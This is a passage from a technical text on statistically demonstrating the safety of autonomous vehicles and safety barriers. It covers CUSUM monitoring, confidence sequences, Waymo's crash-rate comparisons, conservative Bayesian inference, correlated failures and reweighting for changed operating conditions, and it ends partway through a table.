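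False reassurance can arise in the same way. Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and its operator restarts the count of fatality-free miles after each death. The fleet will eventually, by luck, drive 275 million miles without a fatality. On average, this happens after 1.7 billion miles and about 19 fatalities.

#### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed this test in the 1940s to reach decisions with fewer inspections. The analyst chooses two values to distinguish, such as a healthy integrity of 0.75 and a degraded one of 0.50, and keeps a running total of the evidence. A failure is twice as likely with the degraded barrier (0.50 versus 0.25), so each one adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the total. A success is two-thirds as likely, so each one subtracts 0.41.

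For error rates of about 5% each way, the analyst declares the barrier degraded if the total reaches $\ln 19$, or 2.94, declares it healthy if the total falls to −2.94, and otherwise waits for another demand. Six successes and four failures give a total of 0.34, so the analyst keeps collecting data. The test takes roughly 20 demands on average when the barrier matches either value, while a fixed-size test needs 40 for similar error rates.

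#### A cumulative-sum chart for perception failover

Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but a barrier that is healthy this month may deteriorate next month. With a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, monitoring never ends with a finding that the barrier is healthy. The chart's score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of successes cannot mask later failures, as it can when old and new data are pooled.

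A simple rule for failover rounds Wald's steps to whole numbers:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After each demand, add 2 if failover failed or subtract 1 if it worked. If the result is negative, set the score to 0.
3. When the score reaches 10, raise an alarm, restore the original failover setting and investigate.
4. Restart at 0 once the investigation is complete.

Five failures in a row trigger the alarm. The ten taxi operations could not have triggered it in any order, because their four failures raise the score by at most 8. The table gives the average time to an alarm, starting from a score of zero and assuming one demand every two days, as in the earlier fleet example.

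| True integrity | Average demands until an alarm | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (healthy) | 206 | 411 |
| 0.65 | 49 | 98 |
| 0.60 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.50 | 18 | 35 |

The operator would therefore investigate a healthy barrier about once every 14 months. If the operator lowered the threshold to 8, it would detect a fall to 0.50 about four demands sooner but get nearly twice as many false alarms. A sensible threshold depends on how burdensome an investigation is compared with the risk of taxiing behind a weak barrier for another month.

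#### Confidence sequences

A CUSUM raises an alarm but does not give a range for the integrity. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each demand, constructed so that all the intervals contain the true value with at least 95% probability. The analyst can therefore check it at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build it is to calculate, for each candidate failure probability $p$ after $x$ failures in $n$ demands,

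$$R_n(p)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x}\,d\theta}{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}.$$

The numerator of $R_n$ averages the likelihood over all possible failure probabilities, and the denominator is the likelihood for the candidate. If the candidate is the true value, $R_n$ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst therefore discards every candidate whose ratio reaches 20 and keeps the rest.

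After four failures in ten demands, the confidence sequence gives an integrity between 0.19 and 0.92. The ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which assumes the analyst looks at the data only once, runs from 0.26 to 0.88. If failover kept failing 40% of the time, the sequence would need about 95 demands to exclude an integrity of 0.75, whereas the CUSUM would raise an alarm after 32 on average. The CUSUM is faster because it allows occasional false alarms, so it is suited to deciding when to investigate. The confidence sequence is suited to providing a figure for the safety case, provided the integrity has stayed constant.

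### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest published case comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. The company's latest release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study of 56.7 million miles.

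Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The published percentages and differences imply 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark, and 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% Poisson intervals for the reductions are 85% to 99% for serious injuries and 79% to 85% for all injuries.

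The benefit varies by type of crash. The next table covers crashes with any reported injury, with intervals calculated the same way.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
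| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. In RAND's calculation, human drivers have 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, or about three in 271 million, so even driving that distance without a fatality would fall just short of demonstrating parity. That national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorways and rural roads.

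#### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo reweights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, a bigger change than the whole statistical margin of error.

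Location affects the comparison with human drivers even more. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The reported reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

Comparing rates in different units can cause an equally large error. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so US drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

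Waymo also updates its figures every quarter, which raises the problem of repeated checks. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% after about 170 million miles, 94% after 220.6 million and 95% after 271.3 million. The data are about $10^{20}$ times more likely at Waymo's observed rate than at the human rate, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, however often the figures are checked. The interval would reach parity only if the benchmark overstated the human rate more than sixfold.

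The implied number of serious-injury crashes was three in both of the last two releases, but that count could still rise because Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2025 Waymo also refocused its public site on serious injuries, airbag deployments and reported injuries, although it still offers figures for minor crashes as downloads.

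#### An independent check and its critics

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the federal incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

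Some of the detailed results are too uncertain to interpret. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three crashes. In two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars struck another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles struck them 40% less often, though the interval for the 40% reduction just includes no difference.

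Judging the reports was subjective. Of the 64 crashes, Teoh and colleagues classed 39 as only "maybe" reportable and included them to be cautious. Leaving them out would make Waymo's rate 88% lower instead of 68%, well outside the statistical interval of 60% to 75%. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The study also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, because the law does not require companies to report them and no competitor publishes enough to allow a comparison.

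IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard, and suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain why the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

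The average-driver benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or speeding. Waymo defends it because the company wants to measure how its cars change present-day safety, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Using insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo also tried a stricter benchmark limited to recent car models. The reduction in injury claims was 90%, compared with 92% against all cars. The age of the human-driven cars is therefore unlikely to explain the reduction, but their drivers were still a mixture of careful and careless people.

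### Where the Bayesian answer differs

With no failures in $n$ trials and a uniform prior, the Bayesian 95% upper limit on the failure probability is $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$. The frequentist bound has $n$ in place of $n+1$, so a Bayesian analyst would need one fewer trial to reach the same limit, which is one fewer mile in RAND's calculation.

The near-match is partly a coincidence, since a uniform prior on the probability of a fatality in each mile implies an average of one death every two miles before any driving, which nobody believes. With the Jeffreys prior, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 176 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that convenient priors add unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when failures are very rare. A frequentist would see this as a good reason not to use a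 prior.

Zhao and colleagues instead prefer conservative Bayesian inference, because a classical bound cannot take other evidence into account. Under such a bound, a car with a carefully verified emergency-stop system needs the same 275 million miles as one without it. Strigini reports in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that, with 90% prior confidence that a car meets a stricter goal, their approach needs only about a quarter of RAND's mileage, but with 10% prior confidence it needs more.

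Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about whether the stopping rule matters. Suppose failover fails for the fourth time on its tenth demand. The frequentist 95% lower bound on integrity is 0.30 if the analyst planned ten demands and 0.34 if the plan was to stop at the fourth failure. The Bayesian posterior is the same in both cases, and a Bayesian would say that the analyst's intentions are not evidence about the barrier. Frequentists reply that intentions affect how often the whole procedure gives a wrong answer, as happened with the fleet that kept restarting its fatality-free count.

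An alarm needs an error rate whether or not it uses a prior. A Bayesian rule such as "investigate when the posterior probability that integrity is below 0.75 exceeds 95%" can still send engineers to inspect a healthy barrier. Before adopting the rule, the analyst can simulate it on healthy and degraded barriers and compare its detection delays and false alarms with those of the CUSUM.

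## Claims about rare accidents from limited prior beliefs

A safety barrier that fails a quarter of the time soon produces enough data to outweigh most priors. But fatal crashes and runway overruns are so rare that a fleet may operate for years without one. The conclusion then depends largely on what the analyst believed before deployment, including beliefs about whether the safety case is correct.

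### Doubt about the approved figure

Regulators approve airliners and nuclear reactors partly on claims that accidents are extremely improbable. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such claims can fail. They propose including that possibility in the risk figure. Let $q_L$ be the claimed probability of an accident per demand, $p_L$ the confidence that the claim is right, and $q_H$ the highest plausible probability if it is wrong. The expected probability of an accident on the next demand is then at most

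$$p_L\,q_L+(1-p_L)\,q_H.$$

If an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of an accident is $10^{-9}$, and it would be $10^{-3}$ if that claim is wrong, the overall probability is about $10^{-5}$. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Lowering the claimed figure to $10^{-12}$ with the same confidence would make no practical difference, whereas raising the confidence to 99.9% would cut the risk tenfold.

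The same arithmetic applies to the taxiing aircraft. Denney and Pai's bow-tie diagram gives 16 overruns per million taxi operations at dusk in wet conditions. If an analyst is 95% confident that the diagram is right, and thinks the true rate could be 1,000 per million if it is wrong, the expected rate is 65 per million.

Accident-free operation reduces the bound because a very dangerous system would probably have had an accident already. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how fast this happens. After $n$ demands without an accident, the most damaging possibility is a system that fails about once in $n$ demands. A much worse system would have revealed itself, and a much better one would add little risk. For large $n$, the bound is roughly

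$$q_L+\frac{1-p_L}{p_L\,e\,n},\qquad e\approx2.718.$$

In the $10^{-9}$ example, it takes about 410,000 accident-free flights to lower the bound to $10^{-8}$, which is still ten times the original claim. In an example from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, an assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a claim of $10^{-5}$ needs 1,000 accident-free demands to justify a claim of $10^{-4}$.

A fallback claim, which is weaker than the main claim but may hold even if the main one is wrong, can lower the bound on risk in early operation. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per flight and the other 10% have $10^{-2}$. A passenger on a newly certified model then accepts a risk of up to about $10^{-3}$. Safety analyses often contain material that could support a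 fallback claim, such as $10^{-4}$. If the assessor were certain of that fallback, the initial bound would drop to about $10^{-5}$. After some 10,000 accident-free flights, the fallback would add little, because those flights would already be strong evidence against any rate above $10^{-4}$.

Engineers have long informally allowed for doubt by claiming less than they believe. When the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that its software protection system met the original requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands. A review of the wider safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall people reasoning at one stage that they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure.

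The formula shows that this reasoning requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim before any operation, if there is no limit on how bad the system could be. With only 90% confidence, the reasoning works after 44 failure-free demands. The weaker figure is therefore hard to justify on the first day but may be easy to justify soon afterwards, provided that the demands are representative and someone would notice a failure.

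### What a clean record leaves undecided

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering RAND's 275 million miles without a fatality. The chance is 76% at a fatality rate of $10^{-9}$ per mile, 97% at $10^{-10}$ and 99.97% at $10^{-12}$. A fatality-free record is good evidence against the human rate but barely distinguishes between the three lower ones, so the analyst's relative belief in those three will hardly change.

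A complete prior distribution assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, whether or not the analyst has evidence for it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) therefore questions the use of any particular family of distributions when a safety-critical system has little or no failure data. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that we met our goal", but probably not the exact shape of a beta distribution at failure rates below one in a billion.

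### The worst prior consistent with two beliefs

Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars using only two prior beliefs. Let $X$ be the unknown probability of a fatality per mile:

$$\Pr(X\le\epsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(X\ge p_l)=1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the developer's engineering goal, and $\theta$ is the confidence before road testing that the car meets it. The floor $p_l$ is the lowest rate anyone could achieve, since a tyre can fail at speed even if the software is perfect. In the examples, the goal is $1.09\times10^{-10}$, a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the floor is $10^{-15}$.

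Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. Zhao and colleagues look for the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that $X$ is at most some required bound $p$, after $k$ fatalities in $n$ miles. They prove that it puts all its probability on two values, $x_1$ for a car that meets the goal and $x_2$ for a car that exceeds the bound. If $L(x)=x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$ is the likelihood of the record at a fatality rate of $x$, the lowest confidence has the same form as in Salako and Muhammad's analysis of the vehicle monitor:

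$$\frac{\theta\,L(x_1)}{\theta\,L(x_1)+(1-\theta)\,L(x_2)}.$$

To see where the two values come from, take a record with no fatalities and try to make the car look as bad as possible:

1. Remove all probability between the goal and the bound. A car in that range would satisfy the claim, and the stated beliefs do not require any probability there.
2. Put the whole of $\theta$ exactly at the goal, $x_1=\epsilon$. Among cars that meet the goal, these are the least likely to produce a clean record.
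3. Put the remaining $1-\theta$ immediately above the bound, $x_2=p$. Among cars that fail the claim, these are the most likely to produce a clean record.

The two-point prior is used to calculate the most conservative conclusion consistent with the stated beliefs. This does not require believing that a car's fatality rate can take only two values.

Setting the formula equal to the required confidence $c$, with $k=0$, gives the number of fatality-free miles:

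$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which the driving has to raise the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. They start at 9 to 1 with 90% prior confidence, so the factor is 2.1, and at 1 to 9 with 10% prior confidence, so the factor is 171. The next table gives the mileage needed for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the others come from the same formula.

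| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The RAND requirement of 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test driving, because a car that meets the goal is also safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts at 90% is already close to the required 95%, so the 69 million miles only double the odds.

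For the taxiing aircraft, suppose the analyst is 90% confident that overruns occur at most once in 10 million taxi operations, a tenth of the target rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the aircraft meets the target would then take 830,000 operations without an overrun, compared with 3 million using a frequentist bound. At 100 operations a day, that is about 23 years instead of 82.

### Why the goal limits the claim

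If the required bound is stricter than the goal, the lowest confidence in the claim is zero, no matter how far the fleet drives. The assessor has said that the car probably meets the goal, but not how far below the goal its rate might be. The worst prior can therefore place all the probability of meeting the goal on rates between the bound and the goal. The claim then has zero prior probability, and updating with Bayes' theorem cannot raise it.

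Claims of a rate just above the goal also require many clean miles. With 90% prior confidence, a claim of twice the goal rate requires 6.9 billion clean miles, half the frequentist requirement for the same claim. A claim of 10% above the goal rate requires 69 billion, nearly three times the frequentist requirement.

Real assessors would probably object that a long enough failure-free record should justify any claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and consider two additional beliefs that would make this possible. The assessor could state some confidence in a second, stricter figure, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. Alternatively, the assessor could assign some probability to the system having no faults. However small that probability is, enough failure-free operation will bring it close to 1.

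Engineers may be able to defend the belief that simple, formally verified protection software is perfect. Such a belief is much harder to defend for a car that relies on machine learning, and even perfect software would not prevent a fatal tyre failure.

### After a fatality

The method is far more demanding for claims about fatalities. Zhao and colleagues compare it with other approaches for two claims at 95% confidence, using a prior confidence of 90%.

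| Claim and record | RAND's formula | Uniform prior | Conservative inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $8.72\times10^{-9}$ per mile, after 43 fatalities | 5.0 billion miles | 6.4 billion | 78.9 billion |
| At most $4.12\times10^{-9}$ per mile, after 1 fatality | 0.24 billion | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |

The RAND figures give the mileage needed for an even chance of showing that a car with the stated rate is better than human drivers, which is easier than showing that its rate is no higher than stated. Exact frequentist bounds for the claims in the table need about the same mileage as the uniform prior. For the same claims, the conservative requirement is therefore about 12 times higher than the frequentist one with 43 fatalities and more than three times higher with one.

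The floor causes most of this increase. With no fatalities, the least favourable good car is exactly at the goal. Once fatalities occur, it is a car at the floor of $10^{-15}$, which would almost never cause a fatality. Each fatality is therefore strong evidence against the whole group of good cars. The same mechanism caused the collapse in confidence that Salako and Muhammad found after a single false alarm. Raising the floor to $10^{-12}$ would cut the 79 billion miles to 45 billion, and raising it to $10^{-10}$, just below the goal, would cut them to 22 billion.

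The result for 43 fatalities is also hard to accept at face value. A fleet with 43 fatalities in 79 billion miles has an observed fatality rate one-twentieth that of human drivers, yet the assessor has only just reached 95% confidence that its rate is 20% lower. This happens because the worst prior gives no probability to rates between the goal and the claim, the range in which the observed rate lies. This is a form of prior–data conflict, and an assessor who could justify some belief in that range would get a less extreme answer. Zhao and colleagues defend the large difference between the observed rate and the supported claim as serving public safety, because the method avoids optimistic assumptions hidden in the prior.

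A single fatality after a clean run can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a safety claim, even if the developer attributes it to bad luck. Suppose conservative inference has just established parity with human drivers after 69 million miles without a fatality. One fatality raises the total requirement to 1.56 billion miles, so the fleet has to drive about 1.5 billion more without another. The frequentist total after one fatality is only 435 million miles. Conservative inference requires a quarter of the frequentist mileage before the fatality, but more than three times as much after it.

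Restoring a stronger claim usually takes longer. After a billion fatality-free miles, the assessor could claim a rate about 13 times lower than the human rate, and restoring that claim after a fatality would take about 16 billion more. For still stronger claims, the extra mileage peaks at roughly 66 billion, then falls. As the fatality-free record grows without limit, the extra mileage approaches $1/\epsilon$, or 9.2 billion miles, regardless of prior confidence. This is the average distance between fatalities for a car exactly at the goal.

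### A worst case applies to one question

No single prior is the worst for every quantity, so an analyst who finds the worst prior for one quantity and reuses it for another will get an answer that is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this for the confidence that a rate is below a bound and for the expected rate.

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor was initially 90% confident that it met the goal of $1.09\times10^{-10}$. The table gives both quantities under both priors.

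| Prior chosen as the worst for | Confidence in parity with human drivers | Expected fatalities per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in parity | **91%** | $1.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| The expected rate | 96% | $\mathbf{4.0\times10^{-9}}$ |

The figures in bold are the correct worst cases. The prior that gives the lowest confidence places the 10% of doubt just above the human rate, where 10 million clean miles barely reduce its probability. The prior that gives the highest expected rate places the same doubt at nearly ten times the human rate. Clean driving quickly makes such a high rate improbable, so an assessor who used the second prior to judge parity would report 96% confidence when the evidence supports only 91%.

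An analyst needs expected probabilities for a bow-tie diagram, so the bound of Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues is the right one to use there. Zhao and colleagues' theorem is the right one for confidence statements such as "we are 95% confident that overruns are within the target".

### When failures cluster

These results assume that each mile or demand is independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption, extending their earlier theorem from failure-free tests to records with failures. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure immediately follows another. If $\lambda=x$, the trials are independent, and if $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

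$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

At the extreme of $\lambda=1$, this is $1-x$ for any $n$. Such a system fails either every time or never during the whole campaign, so a longer clean record provides no further evidence against it. An assessor who gives this possibility any probability cannot rule it out through failure-free operation.

Slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper confidence bound on a system's failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is $4.7\times10^{-5}$. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of 0.35%, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

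One example for driverless cars uses a goal of $10^{-10}$ fatalities per mile and a claim of $10^{-8}$. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal and gives perfect clustering a 1% probability, confidence in the claim peaks at 98.8% after about 680 million miles without a fatality. It then falls to 97% after 10 billion miles and 50% after 45 billion. By then, even a car that meets the goal should have had four or five fatalities, so perfect clustering becomes a serious alternative explanation for their absence.

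A few failures can prevent this decline. A perfectly clustered system cannot produce both a failure and a long run of successes, so one isolated failure rules it out. If a long run of successes follows, confidence can eventually approach certainty. In Salako and Zhao's analysis, each failure still greatly increases the amount of operation needed. No amount is enough if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior belief in clustering was at least as strong as the belief in the goal. In that case, the lowest confidence stays at zero.

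Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the bound never falls, but it reaches a ceiling. For example, with a 10% prior belief in clustering, the ceiling is 87.5%, because the assessor cannot use the tests to distinguish a perfect system from a perfectly clustered one.

Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor needs evidence to exclude perfect clustering, even for thousands of cars on different roads, where it could reasonably seem absurd. They give mundane reasons why a clean record could mislead: the inputs may all have been easy, the test generator may never produce difficult ones, or the detection process may miss failures. The last explanation is weak for fatal crashes, which a fleet is unlikely to overlook, but much stronger for perception failover, which can fail without anyone noticing.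 Their model is also simple, since each outcome depends only on the previous one and the strength of that dependence never changes.

### Several beliefs instead of one

An assessor may have more detailed beliefs than "90% confident in the goal". *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of intervals and has the assessor assign a probability to each. It then finds the lowest probability, consistent with those beliefs, that the software will handle the next $m$ demands without failure. As the intervals become narrower, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

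The paper takes the probabilities of three intervals from a uniform prior and compares the intervals with that prior. The claim is that the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands.

| Failures seen | Demands needed with the uniform prior | Demands needed with three intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

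The gap is tenfold with zero failures, drops to about fivefold once failures occur, and stays there. An unjustified assumption about the precise shape of the prior, that it was uniform, had therefore been taking the place of most of the testing.

With only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of surviving the next demands to zero, no matter how many successes come before or after it. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. The paper argues that a worst case of zero is not too conservative, because it reflects only how little the assessor has been able to justify.

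After a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and restart the count. The paper cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix made no difference.

### Where 90% confidence could come from

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million depends entirely on the 90% prior belief. Zhao and colleagues use that figure as an illustration and say that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. They suggest drawing evidence from simulation, verification of safety subsystems and the record of similar systems.

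Simulation can in principle provide the required distance. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. If every simulated mile were as informative as a real one and none included a fatality, 10 billion miles would give 66% frequentist confidence in the goal of $1.09\times10^{-10}$, and 90% confidence would require 21 billion miles. But the simulator has to reproduce the rare situations that lead to deaths. If an assessor is only 80% sure that it does, and has no other evidence for the goal, further simulation cannot raise the prior confidence above 80%.

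A less ambitious goal makes the belief much easier to support. For a goal of ten times safer than human drivers, 90% confidence would take 2.1 billion simulated miles instead of 21 billion. The real driving needed to show parity would rise only from 69 million miles to 76 million. But the assessor could never use this belief to claim that the car is more than ten times safer.

Verification is most convincing for simple parts. A subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it with conventional methods. Proof that the subsystem meets its requirements supports a belief about fatalities only if the developer also shows that the subsystem will act in nearly every situation that could otherwise kill someone. On the runway, engineers might prove that the emergency braking software responds correctly to every command. They would still need evidence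 that something issues the command when the aircraft strays, and that the brakes hold on a wet surface.

The most direct evidence is how often such claims have proved correct for similar systems. An assessor would need 29 comparable claims, all correct, to be 95% confident that at least 90% of such claims are correct. No such collection exists for driverless cars, and checking even one claim of $1.09\times10^{-10}$ would take tens of billions of miles of driving. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Strigini mentions a planned report on airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service.

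*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against using them to judge safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a real danger, and they may become less attentive as the software improves. A falling disengagement rate also does not guarantee that the latest update made the car safer. According to the 2020 paper, such a forecast could supply a prior belief if someone showed that its statements of 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested the models at that level.

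A prior confidence of 90% is therefore much easier to justify for a small, verified protection system with a modest target than for a whole car with a goal of one fatality in 9 billion miles. Instead of choosing a figure, an assessor can work backwards from the operating record to find the prior confidence a claim requires. After 100 million fatality-free miles, 95% confidence in parity with human drivers requires a prior confidence of at least 87%. Reviewers can then debate whether the pre-deployment evidence justifies 87% without agreeing on an exact prior.

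## When deployment differs from testing

An assessor who judges a fleet by 100 million fatality-free miles assumes that the next 100 million will be much like them. Every estimate so far, Bayesian or frequentist, has relied on some version of that assumption. If the fleet moves to a rainier city, its accident rate can rise even if the cars stay the same, and the assessor could not predict that rise from the old record.

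### A wetter runway

Suppose the taxiing aircraft exceeds its allowed offset in 0.1% of operations on a dry runway and 2% on a wet one. If 10% of the test operations were on a wet runway, the overall rate in testing was

$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.02=0.0029.$$

If 30% of operations in service are wet, the overall rate is

$$0.7\times0.001+0.3\times0.02=0.0067.$$

The aircraft is as good as before, but the risk is 2.3 times higher in service than in testing. With 10,000 operations in each setting, an analyst would expect 29 excursions in testing and 67 in service. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 comparisons, so an analyst who saw only the totals would probably look for a barrier that had deteriorated.

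The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the wet failure rate doubles to 4% during a dry season in which only 5% of operations are wet, the overall rate barely changes, to 0.00295, and the problem will not be apparent from it until the rain returns.

Both mistakes disappear if the analyst keeps a separate count for each condition. The overall rate is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of operation in condition $i$ and $p_i$ is the failure rate in that condition. Reweighting means taking the $p_i$ from the tests and the $w_i$ from service. It gives the right answer as long as the rate within each condition is the same in both.

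Reweighting can leave a large margin of error if few tests covered the condition that now matters. If 1,000 of 10,000 tests were wet, the reweighted estimate of 0.0067 has a standard error of about 0.0013. Splitting the tests evenly between wet and dry would have cut this to 0.0007. A test team can concentrate on difficult conditions without biasing the reweighted estimate if someone records the condition of every test.

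A record with no failures gives no separate rates to reweight, but it still limits how much a change of mix can matter. By the rule of three, $n$ clean operations give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the overall rate. If the shares change from $w_i$ to $w_i'$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{n}\,\max_i\frac{w_i'}{w_i},$$

because in the worst case all the risk lies in the condition whose share grew most. Three million taxi operations without an overrun, a tenth of them wet, would show that the aircraft meets its target of one per million. At 30% wet, the same record supports only a claim of three per million. If a condition never occurred in testing, the ratio is infinite and the record sets no limit at all.

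### Learning the mix and the rates separately

The shares are uncertain too, especially early in deployment. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, updates the shares and the accident rates as two separate problems and then combines them:

1. A Dirichlet distribution describes the shares. It extends the beta distribution to several shares that add up to one, and its parameters act like earlier miles in each condition. The analyst adds the new miles to them.
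2. A beta distribution describes the accident rate in each condition. The analyst updates it with the miles and accidents from that condition only.
3. The analyst averages the rates, weighted by the shares, to get a distribution for the overall accident rate.

Popov's example has five operating conditions and five cars that drive 100 miles each without an accident. The table gives the averages that follow from the paper's priors and mileages, with rates per 1,000 miles.

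| Condition | Share before | Rate before | Miles driven | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.6 | 127 | 22.8% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5 | 123 | 22.2% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.3 | 109 | 24.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 76 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
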